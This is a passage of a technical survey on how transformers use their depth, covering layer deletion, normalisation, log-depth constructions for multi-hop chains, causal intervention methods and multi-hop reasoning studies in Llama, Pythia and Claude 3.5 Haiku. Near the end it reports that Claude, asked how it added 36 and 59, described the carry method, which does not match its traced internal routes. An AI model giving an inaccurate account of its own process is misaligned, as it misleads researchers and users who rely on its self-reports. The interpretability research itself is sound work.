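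In one version, all the teacher's layers had identical weights, so its residual stream followed a smooth path that a shallower student could approximate in larger steps. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, so the stream moved like a random walk, with no smooth path for the student to follow.

| Teacher's layers | State of training | Depth exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Finished | About 3 |
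| Identical | Early or unfinished | About 1 |
| Different | Finished or unfinished | About 1 |

The value of 3 matches the prediction for small misses in unrelated directions. As a further check, Liu and colleagues used two MLPs per block so that the students could take each step more accurately. The exponent rose to about 4 with the smooth teacher but stayed near 1 with the random one, as one would expect if only the smooth teacher's students were following a path.

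The exponent of 1 in unfinished training has another cause. Before a student has learned its steps well, each layer makes an error of about 1/ℓ. If these errors are independent, they add up to √ℓ/ℓ = 1/√ℓ, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ, as it does with averaging.

This weakens the inference to language models. The students learned most slowly when the teacher put nearly all its probability on a few outputs, which is common in next-token prediction, and real training runs stop when the budget runs out, not when the loss stops falling. A language model on a smooth path could therefore also show an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues reject this explanation partly because they want a law for fully trained networks, and partly because neighbouring updates in language models are weakly correlated. But in the toy experiments, successive updates were far from parallel even in students of the smooth teacher.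 The toy also had no task with reusable intermediate results, so it can't show what exponent would result from composition.

### Several ensembles in a row

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are compatible with a weaker kind of composition. Layers might form groups, each with its own function, and average their errors only within a group. Suppose the first half of the network finds Texas and the second half finds Austin. Each half has ℓ/2 layers, so its squared error is 2σ²/ℓ, and if the two errors add, the total is 4σ²/ℓ. The exponent is still 1, even though the second group depends on the result of the first.

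They illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They added noise to the landmark's name so that Pythia 12B failed, then restored one residual stream vector at a time from the run without noise. Restoring a vector helped at the landmark's name in an earlier range of layers and at "downtown" in a later range. They compared these ranges with published results for three other models and found that each range covered roughly the same share of the network, however many layers the network had. More layers would then enlarge the existing groups without adding new ones.

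The example is suggestive, but it rests on one prompt. Liu and colleagues tried it on six Pythia models, and only the largest gave "Seattle" enough probability for the test to work. They also take successful restoration at many neighbouring layers as a sign of redundancy within each group. But a restored vector contains everything that earlier layers wrote at that position, so restoring it can work at ten successive depths even if a single layer supplied the fact.

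The average loss can also hide composition on rare inputs, just as it can hide the damage from deleting a layer. If extra depth lowered the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand, the average would fall by only 0.002. For a model with a loss of 2.5, that is a fifth of the fitted equation's typical error.

### Is a deep model a stretched shallow one?

Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Each map multiplies the small model's residual stream by a matrix to predict the large model's stream on the same text. If the large model's extra layers did new kinds of computation, they should be hard to predict from any layer of the small model.

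Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the small model best predicted the middle of the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps. This agrees with the smaller angles in deeper Pythia models and with groups of layers that grow in proportion to the model's depth.

But the diagonal shows only which layer predicts best, and even the best prediction can miss a new result. The error is measured relative to the length of the whole vector. If the large model's stream has length 10 and a newly computed result, such as the answer to a sub-question, contributes a part of length 1 at right angles to the rest, a map that misses the result completely can still have an error of only 10 percent.

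A diagonal could also appear simply because both streams begin as a description of the current token and end as a prediction of the next one. Points at similar stages of this change will resemble each other even if the large model also computes something new on the way. The small model's stream has 1,536 dimensions and the large model's has 5,120, so a linear map from the smaller space can't fill the larger one, and some of the error comes from this difference in width rather than from depth. A better test for composition would use questions that only the deeper model can answer, and check whether the shallow model's activations predict the deeper model's intermediate answers.

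### When the residual stream outgrows its layers

If most layers make small, similar updates, the architecture might be the cause. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points to the growth of the residual stream. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the stream has a length of about 8 after 64 layers, and the next layer would have to write a vector of similar length to overwrite it. Training could enlarge the weights of late layers to compensate, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most models are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

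Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame the pre-norm arrangement, which doesn't rescale the stream itself. (This is a different group from the Sun and colleagues who rearranged the layers of Llama 2.) They deleted layers one at a time from three pre-norm models, DeepSeek 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 2 13B, and found that removing many of the later ones made little difference on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model that rescales the stream after each addition, deleting late layers did the most harm.

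BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so Sun and colleagues also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in their normalisation. The reversal appeared again, which is good evidence that normalisation affects where the dispensable layers are.

Their theory is less conclusive. The derivative of a pre-norm layer is the identity matrix plus a term that shrinks as the stream grows, so a late layer passes its input through almost unchanged. According to the abstract, the stream's variance grows exponentially with depth, but the proof allows anything from linear to exponential growth, and with linear growth the layers would approach the identity much more slowly. A small change to the stream can also change the prediction, as the skipping test on Llama 3.1 70B showed.

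As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input to layer ℓ by √ℓ. It lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a one-billion-parameter model. In the 130-million-parameter model, it made the damage from deleting a layer more even across depth, so the late layers mattered more.

Two other papers found less benefit from LayerNorm Scaling. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the scaling had almost the same loss as the ordinary version, a lower depth score, and predictions that settled earlier. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes another design for deep transformers, reports that models with the scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512.

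The conflict may come from the length of training. Kapl and colleagues used about 235 tokens per parameter, whereas Sun and colleagues trained their billion-parameter model on about 9. The scaling could also weaken late layers. If layers write independent vectors in proportion to their inputs, layer 32 adds a vector about 18 percent as long as the stream without the scaling, but only about 9 percent as long with it. Any benefit would have to come from how the weights change during training, when the unscaled stream can grow much faster than in this estimate.

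### Training the same design to use more layers

Kapl and colleagues also show that a pre-norm network can make good use of its late layers if it trains differently. They began with a 4-layer model and repeatedly inserted four layers, copied from existing ones, in the middle until it had 24. The copies diverged as training continued. The grown models had the same design as an ordinary 24-layer model but higher depth scores. On a synthetic reasoning task, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer.

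With the better of two ways of choosing which layers to copy, accuracy rose from 13.8 to 18.6 percent on math word problems and from 34.8 to 47.3 percent on a set of synthetic reasoning tasks. The average loss on ordinary text was 1.96 in both cases. The relation between depth and average loss may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model can combine intermediate results. The model with LayerNorm Scaling also improved on the synthetic tasks, reaching 44.4 percent despite its low depth score, but it did worse than the ordinary model on word problems.

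The grown models also combined serial and interchangeable parts. Swapping neighbouring blocks of four layers harmed them less than it harmed the ordinary model. Reversing four consecutive layers did much more harm than swapping blocks, especially when the four layers straddled two blocks. In the middle of the network, the third layer of each block depended directly on nearly all the layers before it. A test that moved only whole blocks would have missed most of this dependence.

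Sharing weights between layers also changes how a network uses depth. In an ordinary transformer, a lookup stored in layer 5 isn't available in layer 15 unless training stores it there again. MoEUT reuses a small group of layers, so the same lookup can run at several depths and use the result of an earlier lookup. At 244 million parameters, *MoEUT* (2024) found that repeating two layers, A and B, as ABABAB worked better than repeating a single layer or not sharing weights.

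Csordás and colleagues found that MoEUT used more of its depth on arithmetic than an ordinary transformer did. They also trained both designs without requiring them to predict the text of the question, which is mostly unpredictable. Both then used more layers on the answer, so depth use depends on the training objective as well as the architecture. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT's accuracy rose from 36 to 63 percent, and the ordinary transformer's from 41 to 48. When the models had to predict the question, MoEUT was less accurate than the ordinary transformer even though it used more of its depth. MoEUT also normalises differently from a pre-norm model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights across layers.

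Networks can develop redundancy without training methods that switch off parts of them. The students in the toy experiments averaged their errors without dropout or weight decay, and the image classifiers of Veit and colleagues tolerated deletions despite being trained without layer dropping. Such methods can still strengthen the tendency. The 2024 study *LayerShuffle* fine-tuned image transformers with their layers in random order. Zhu (2026) reports in *Möbius Learning* that this made them more robust to reordering and missing layers, but less accurate in the original order.

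Zhu's own method varies the order of layers from the start of training. It divides a version of GPT-2 small into four groups of layers and runs them in the order 0123, 1230, 2301 or 3012, depending on which of four machines supplied the text. Every group therefore has to work in both early and late positions. The comparison model always uses the order 0123, and both models can run through all four groups several times.

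| Passes through all four groups | Loss with fixed order | Loss with rotated orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.304 | 3.474 |
| 2 | 3.289 | 3.345 |
| 6 | 3.256 | 3.248 |
| 10 | 3.246 | 3.240 |
| 15 | 3.242 | 3.234 |

Zhu emphasises that rotation performs better from six passes onwards and concludes that a group of layers doesn't need a fixed position. However, the gains are below 0.01, and the preliminary report gives only one result per setting. The rotated and fixed orders also become almost the same with many passes. Six passes of 2301 are equivalent to 23, then five passes of 0123, then 01, so only the beginning and end differ from the fixed order. With a single pass, as in an ordinary transformer, rotation raised perplexity by about 18 percent.

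## When must a computation run in steps, and how would the steps show?

A 32-layer transformer has 64 sublayers, counting attention and MLPs separately, that run in sequence before it produces a token. A longer chain of reasoning may not need more layers, because many chains have shortcuts. A network that takes a shortcut may never compute the intermediate answers that a person would write down. A test for sub-questions can therefore fail because it checks for different sub-questions from the ones the network uses.

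### Eight hops in eight, three or one rounds

Suppose that in a company A reports to B, B to C, and so on up to I. A prompt lists these facts in scrambled order, and the question is who is eight levels above A. The network can do many lookups at once in each round, but no lookup can use another's result from the same round.

The obvious method goes hop by hop. The first round finds B, the second uses B to find C, and the eighth finds I.

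Doubling is faster. In the first round, each person's entry in the list gets their boss's boss, so A gets C, C gets E, E gets G and G gets I. The second round joins these two-level links in pairs, connecting A to E and E to I. The third joins those two four-level links, connecting A to I. In general, following k hops takes log₂ k rounds, rounded up.

The third method is a memorised shortcut that leads from A to I in one round. It works if the reporting lines never change. If each of ten people could report to any of the other nine, the network would need a stored answer for each of about 3.5 billion possible lists.

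| Method | Rounds | Person found above A after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Hop by hop | 8 | B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I |
| Doubling | 3 | C, E, I |
| Memorised shortcut | 1 | I |

Doubling is serial because each round needs the results of the one before, but it doesn't trace the hops in order. The network never links A to D, F, G or H, and it links G to I in the first round, when it has traced the chain from A only as far as C. A researcher who expected B, C and D to appear in successive layers could wrongly conclude that the network wasn't working in steps.

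This also weakens some of the evidence from harder questions. Csordás and colleagues found that their depth score didn't rise with the number of hops. But going from two hops to four adds two rounds to the hop-by-hop method and only one to doubling, and a one-round increase is easier to miss. The family stories that Curth and colleagues used suit doubling well, because a mother's brother is an uncle wherever the pair occurs in the chain. With doubling, chains of 2 to 10 relationships would need only one to four rounds.

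### How much depth a long chain needs

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied systems with a fixed set of states and a rule for how each input changes the state. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who related depth to loss.) A light switch, for example, has two states and two inputs, "press" and "do nothing". Tracking the switch's state through T inputs seems to take T steps.

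The shortcut is to combine the inputs without tracking the state. Two presses cancel out whether the light was on or off, so a network can replace each pair of inputs with its combined effect, then combine those effects in pairs, and so on. A thousand inputs take about ten rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this for any system with finitely many states, using depth that grows as log T for T inputs. The width of the residual stream grows with the number of states, and the width of the MLPs grows with the square of that number.

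Some systems need even less depth. A single layer is enough for the switch, because attention can count the presses at all positions at once and the MLP can check whether the count is even. Liu and colleagues show that a fixed depth works at any length for every "solvable" system, roughly one that breaks down into counters and memory units. However, the width they prove sufficient grows at least exponentially with the number of states. Tracking shuffles of five objects is not solvable. For such systems, a transformer with fixed depth, limited numerical precision and a width that grows only polynomially must fail on long enough inputs, unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of problem that complexity theorists believe to be different, are the same.

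Training can find these shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such systems, using sequences of 100 inputs. For each system, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99 percent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind, though training was unstable. On the switch task, accuracy fell when the number of presses was unusual for the training data, as one would expect if the network was counting presses. Its intermediate result would then be the count, and a probe for the state of the light after each press would test for something the network didn't need to compute.

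Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study chains much closer to the company example. Their task extends what induction heads do. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a, and the letter after the previous a is b, which is one hop. The letter after the b before that one is c, which makes two hops. They prove that a transformer with one attention head per layer can follow k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. One hop takes two layers, as in an ordinary induction head, and eight hops take five.

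Small trained models matched the formula closely. On strings of 100 letters, models with four, five and six layers learned to follow up to about 4, 8 and 16 hops, respectively. Their attention patterns also resembled the intermediate results in the proof, so they seem to have learned something like doubling rather than another solution of the same depth.

The proof that fewer layers aren't enough depends on an unproven conjecture about networks of computers that each hold only a small part of the input. According to the conjecture, the number of communication rounds such a network needs to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points grows at least as fast as log N. Sanford and colleagues show that these computers could imitate a transformer using a constant number of rounds per layer, so a transformer that followed the chain with too few layers would refute the conjecture. The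 result also assumes that the chain gets longer as the prompt does, and that the model's width times its number of heads grows more slowly than the number of hops. It therefore sets no minimum depth for an eight-hop question in a model thousands of dimensions wide.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turn this kind of theorem into limits for particular depths. They prove that log-depth transformers can recognise any regular language, a class of patterns that a system with finitely many states can check. Their construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n tokens, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 32-layer model has room for six doublings, or 64 tokens, and an 80-layer model for 18, or about 262,000. (The introduction gives higher figures, 107 and 440,000, because it leaves out the rounding.)

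To test how depth and width matter in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track shuffles of five objects. Each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the construction. Width was a poor substitute for depth on this task, since doubling the width of six-layer models extended the sequences they could handle by only about seven tokens.

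Not every chain can shrink like this. Merrill and Sabharwal note that log-depth transformers can't solve certain problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, unless every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time also has a very fast parallel solution, which most theorists doubt. The proofs of the upper limits show only that suitable weights exist, not that a language model trained on ordinary text has them.

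### Links in the prompt and facts in the weights

All of these shortcuts work on information in the prompt. In the company example, each link has its own place in the text, so the network can extend all the links at once. Merrill and Sabharwal show how much workspace this may take in their second theorem, which is about determining whether a path connects two points in a graph of n points.

Their transformer records which pairs of points have a path of at most one step between them, then two, four and so on. Each doubling takes two layers. The first checks, for every start i, midpoint k and end j, whether there are paths from i to k and from k to j. The second checks, for each i and j, whether both paths exist for any k. A 32-layer model can handle up to 128 points, but it needs a blank token for every combination of i, k and j, or about 2.1 million. An 80-layer model can handle up to about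 2.1 billion points, but it needs about 10²⁸ blank tokens. The construction also lets some attention heads read later tokens, which an ordinary language model can't do.

None of these theorems covers facts stored in the weights. The prompt about Dallas has no "Texas" token at which the model could retrieve "Austin" in advance. The model retrieves the capital by giving some layer an input that represents Texas, so it has to identify Texas first, unless it looks up the capitals of several likely states at once and chooses among them later. The residual stream would then have to keep all the candidates distinct.

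The alternative is to store the combined fact that Dallas leads to Austin, which is the memorised shortcut again. This works for common questions but would take too much storage in general. With 20 relations such as "capital of" and "located in", there are 400 two-step combinations and 25.6 billion eight-step ones, each with its own table of answers.

A lookup also has to come at the right depth. If the model identifies an obscure town's state only after the layers that store capitals, it needs another copy of those facts in later layers, or a loop that runs the earlier layers again. The way these lookups work suggests, but does not prove, that an ordinary transformer will combine facts stored in its weights hop by hop or use memorised combinations, and will fail on some chains that are well within its total depth.

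### From reading a sub-answer to tracing its route

Suppose we claim that a model finds "Texas" and uses it to find "Austin". Reading "Texas" from some layer with a probe is the weakest evidence for this, since the information may be there without having any effect.

Texas becoming readable before Austin is somewhat better evidence, but this comparison is easy to get wrong. Each state has one capital, so if every prompt asks for a capital, the labels "Texas" and "Austin" apply to the same prompts. Training on either label would then produce the same classifier, and Texas and Austin would seem to appear in the same layer. Researchers can avoid this by including prompts that ask for other facts about the same states, or by using the logit lens, which isn't trained on such labels. Even then, the order might reflect only how easily each method detects its target.

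An interchange intervention tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs the model on a base prompt, here the Dallas question, and on a source prompt about Oakland. They then take the part of the activation that supposedly represents the state from the source run, put it in the base run, and let the remaining layers finish. If f finds the state from a prompt and g finds the answer from a prompt and a state, the claim predicts the output

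g(base prompt, f(source prompt))

which is Sacramento. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of prompt pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

If both prompts ask for a capital and the researcher replaces the entire vector at the last token, the output may become Sacramento just because the replacement vector already contained that answer. A better source prompt asks for the nickname of the state containing Oakland, which is the Golden State. Sacramento is then the answer to neither prompt, and the model can reach it only by combining the state from the source with the other prompt's request for a capital. A source about San Antonio is a useful control because that city is also in Texas, so the output should still be Austin.

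Even this result doesn't show that the model looked up a capital. The representation of California might raise the scores of all Californian cities while the word "capital" separately raises the scores of all capitals, and Sacramento would score highest because it gets both increases. Path patching can distinguish these cases. It replaces Texas with California only in the input to one later component, such as an attention head that supposedly looks up capitals, while every other component still receives Texas. If the output changes to Sacramento, the effect runs through that head. Csordás and colleagues used the same idea when they subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer.

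*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats interchange interventions, path patching and several related methods as parts of one theory. In this theory, an algorithm correctly describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

All these tests need a specific claim about which sub-question the network answers. If a network doubles the number of levels it has climbed up the company in each round, replacing E with another name after the second round would change the final answer. But there would be no F at A's position, and its absence wouldn't be evidence against serial computation.

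### Splitting an effect between two routes

If a model answers through both an intermediate result and a direct association, researchers can use mediation analysis to measure how much each route contributes. They change one route while holding the other fixed.

The logit difference is the logit of Austin minus the logit of Sacramento. It is +2.0 for the Dallas prompt and −2.0 for the Oakland prompt, so changing the city shifts it by 4.0. The researcher starts from the Oakland run and restores the Dallas activations along one route at a time.

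| Route through the state | Direct route | Margin | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Oakland | −2.0 | 0 |
| Dallas | Oakland | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| Oakland | Dallas | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dallas | Dallas | +2.0 | 4.0 |

The route through the state restores 2.5 by itself, enough to put Austin ahead of Sacramento. The direct route alone restores 1.0, which leaves Sacramento ahead. Together they restore 4.0, so an extra 0.5 appears only when both routes carry Dallas. A neuron that activates only when it receives both cues would have this effect. Like the 0.1 in the two-block network, the extra 0.5 belongs to no single path.

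Because of this remainder, each route's share of the effect depends on the starting point. In the Dallas run, switching the state route to Oakland lowers the margin by 3.0, from +2.0 to −1.0, while switching only the direct route lowers it by 1.5. The state route therefore accounts for 62.5 percent of the effect when restored and 75 percent when removed. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one leaves out the 0.5 that depends on both routes.

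Averages add another ambiguity. A mean of 2.5 could come from a model that mixes both routes on every prompt, or from one that finds the state for some cities and uses memorised answers for others. We can distinguish these cases only by looking at the results for individual prompts. Self-repair can also distort the split, since later components may respond to the patch itself.

### When an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

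In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English language model with an added neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A probe would read gender from this neuron perfectly, yet removing it would not change the model's output.

The same idle neuron can make the result of an interchange intervention misleading. Researchers usually replace only one direction in the stream, which they often find with distributed alignment search. This method trains a mapping so that swaps change the output as the claim predicts. Suppose the claim is a nonsense one, that "man" requires the verb "is" and "woman" requires "are". The idle neuron has the value −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", while another direction controls the verb and has the value −1, for singular, in both sentences. The search can pick the diagonal, which is the sum of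 the two values.

That sum is −4 for "man" and +2 for "woman". To give the "man" sentence the sum from the "woman" sentence, the intervention moves along the diagonal, adding 3 to each reading and so 6 to the sum. The verb reading rises from −1 to +2, and the model switches to "are". The reverse swap lowers the verb reading from −1 to −4, and the verb stays singular. The intervention gives the predicted output in both cases, although gender never affects the verb in the model's own computation.

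Sutter and colleagues found such combinations in real models. In Pythia 1B, they made the gender of the subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, they made two-digit sums behave as if the model had a variable for carrying the one, so that 27 + 64 gave 81 instead of 91. The second case is more worrying because researchers would expect to find a sub-answer like a carry. But when they removed the two-dimensional subspace that supposedly held the carry, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1. The small drop is strong evidence that addition didn't depend on the subspace, but other components could have compensated.

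They also suggest comparing the direction that separates singular from plural subjects with the direction that controls the verb. The two largely matched for genuine subject-verb agreement but were at right angles in the false cases.

After the "man" and "woman" swap, the idle neuron has the value 0, which no real sentence produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that activations outside their natural range can switch on "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are normally inactive in that context. If x never exceeds 1.4 on real inputs, the block f₂(x) = max(0, x − 1.5) from the two-block example does nothing, but an intervention that pushes x to 2 makes it output 0.5. The model's output then changes through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. An activation taken whole from another prompt is one that the model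 can produce, but replacing only part of an activation can create a combination that no prompt would produce.

Unusual activations don't always invalidate a result. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov's group argued in 2024 that an intervention is misleading if it relies on directions that have no effect on the output. Wu's group replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers don't use. The intervention in the "man" and "woman" example is faulty because it joins an idle direction to another that it has no connection with in the model.

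### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually allows only linear mappings, such as rotations of the residual stream, so it could miss a state that the model represents in a more complicated way. A more flexible mapping might find such a state, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on flexibility, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it.

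The proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic. If every prompt produces a unique activation, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the prompt from it, compute what the algorithm would do, and select a new activation that produces the required output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

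Their experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. On the task of completing sentences about Mary and John, flexible mappings reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, while linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. Flexible mappings also erased a difference between layers in a small network trained to compare pairs of objects. With linear mappings, the match became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results, but with flexible ones every layer matched almost equally well.

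*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but draws the milder conclusion that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, because the right interventions would change its behavior as each algorithm predicts. It argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs, which a contrived mapping probably won't do. For example, if a model really compares a price with two limits, the same internal variable should still work when the prices are in a different currency.

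Sutter and colleagues also point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee that the mapping can be learned from limited data or will work on unseen inputs. But their random networks passed the test even on prompts held out from the search, so testing on more sentences of the same kind isn't enough. For the Dallas question, a stricter test would fit the mapping on some states and question wordings and test it on others. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the accuracy comes from the mapping itself.

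A linear mapping is safer, but the false carry shows that it can also mislead. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between an algorithm and a network doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. A successful swap at layer 12 is therefore weak evidence that the model finds Texas there, unless the same mapping fails at earlier layers.

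## Do language models answer multi-step questions one step at a time?

Language models answer some multi-step questions by finding an intermediate answer and then using it, but they also rely on direct associations between the question and the answer, and both routes can contribute on the same prompt. The evidence for steps that depend on each other is strongest in small networks trained on made-up facts. For large models, the evidence comes from a few interventions and from many experiments that only decode entities from the residual stream, with conflicting results about their order.

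Researchers call the unstated answer to an earlier hop a bridge entity. In the Dallas question, it is Texas.

### Two hops in Llama 2

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for each hop separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

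To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and read the score for the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They compared this with the score when the prompt named a different song, "Thriller", or asked for a plagiarist of "Superstition" instead of its singer. If the model didn't work out who the singer was, the original prompt should score higher about half the time. When the song changed, the original prompt scored higher in 71 percent of cases in the smallest model and 78 percent in the largest, at the best layer. When the relation changed, the figures were 63 and 76 percent.

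In the smallest model, the 71 percent comes from the last layer, which is too late for a second hop because no later layer can use its output. A high score there may mean only that the model is predicting the name as the next words, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder".

To test the second hop, the researchers moved the residual stream slightly in the direction that raises the score for Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did on 64 percent of prompts in the smallest model and 61 percent in the largest, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

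In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on at most 46 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent by chance. But the tests' separate success rates were 71 and 64 percent, and two unrelated tests with those rates would both succeed about 45 percent of the time, so the joint rate adds almost no evidence. The results for particular types of question are more convincing. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the joint rate was above 64 percent for 12 of the 52 types.

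The second test is an intervention, so it bears on whether the answer depends on the bridge entity. But the change to the residual stream is tiny and may not resemble anything the model does on its own. Yang and colleagues didn't try to establish which hop comes first or whether each happens at a fixed depth.

### A second hop that starts too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each entity first appears. In their example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They used Patchscopes, which inserts a vector from one prompt into another. The second prompt lists names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and the inserted vector replaces the last name in the list. If the model then described John Lennon, they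 counted the vector as encoding him.

They read the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" and the answer at the last token of the whole prompt. The table gives the average layer where each first appeared. The last column covers questions that the model answered correctly.

| Model | Layers in the model | Bridge entity, question answered correctly | Bridge entity, question answered wrongly | Final answer |
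|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared on average about 4 to 9 layers before the answer. This is evidence that the steps happen in order, but the two averages cover partly different questions, because Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only 46 to 75 percent of the correctly answered questions and the final answer in 71 to 86 percent.

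Biran and colleagues tested whether the end of the prompt depends on information from "Imagine" by stopping the last token from attending to that position in seven neighbouring layers at a time. Using this test and two methods of reading the residual stream, they detected information moving between the two positions in 78 to 97 percent of correctly answered questions. Blocking attention shows that the last token uses information from "Imagine", but the same would be true of a model that goes straight from the song to Yoko Ono.

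They also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. They suspected that the model had sometimes found John Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the fact about his wife. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue. With this "back-patching", the model could answer between 32 and 66 percent of these questions correctly, depending on the model and the position.

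Those figures are a best case, because a question counts as solved if any combination of layers works. A 32-layer model has up to 496 combinations. If each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of giving the right answer by luck, 39 percent of questions would count as solved. The real chance is unknown, and neighbouring combinations are unlikely to be independent.

Back-patching also runs a vector through more layers, which might help regardless of what caused the error. The table only partly supports the idea that failed questions have a late first hop. The bridge entity appeared later on failed questions in four of the models, but slightly earlier in the other two. None of these experiments replaced John Lennon with another performer to see whether the answer changed, so they are weaker evidence that the answer depends on the bridge entity than that the hops happen in order.

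### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues made such a replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Dallas prompt. They first approximated the model's MLPs with a large set of features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, and traced how the features affected each other. Features for Dallas and "state" activated features for Texas, which combined with features that promote capital cities to activate features that promote Austin.

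They then suppressed the model's Texas features and added California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. Features for Georgia produced Atlanta, and features for British Columbia produced Victoria. Features for China and the Byzantine Empire produced Beijing and Constantinople, but only with a stronger intervention.

This interchange intervention on one part of the activations shows that the answer can depend on the model's representation of the state. It doesn't rule out that the model combines cues for Texan cities with cues for capitals, but the cues for Texan cities would still depend on the first hop.

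The trace also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so this prompt involves both the serial route and the memorised shortcut. The successful replacement doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention. A trace of one prompt can't show whether the model finds the state at the same depth for other cities.

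### Two routes to 95

In another example from the same work, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel pathways. One estimates that the sum is about 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Later features combine the two results to get 95.

Neither route has to find the exact sum by itself. If the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, knowing that the last digit is 5 is enough to identify 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

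The two routes in the middle of the computation are parallel, since neither depends on the other. But they aren't redundant, because each supplies information that the other lacks. The final step is serial because it depends on both.

The usual written method adds 6 and 9, carries the one, and then adds the tens. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described this method. The description doesn't match the traced routes, so someone who relied on it and searched for a carry could miss the steps the model actually takes.

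Some of the last-digit features also became active outside arithmetic problems, such as in a journal citation where the model could predict the year of publication by adding the volume number to the year before the first volume. The model can therefore use the same step in different tasks, which is close to the flexible composition that Csordás and colleagues found little evidence for.

### Correct answers without a bridge entity

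"Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear together in text, so a model could connect them through a memorised shortcut, without identifying John Lennon.

Biran and colleagues tried to remove such cases before their experiments. If a model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is" with Yoko Ono, they dropped the full question for that model. This removed 10 to 14 percent of their 82,020 questions. The share of correct answers that came from shortcuts could be much higher, because the total also includes every question the model got wrong.

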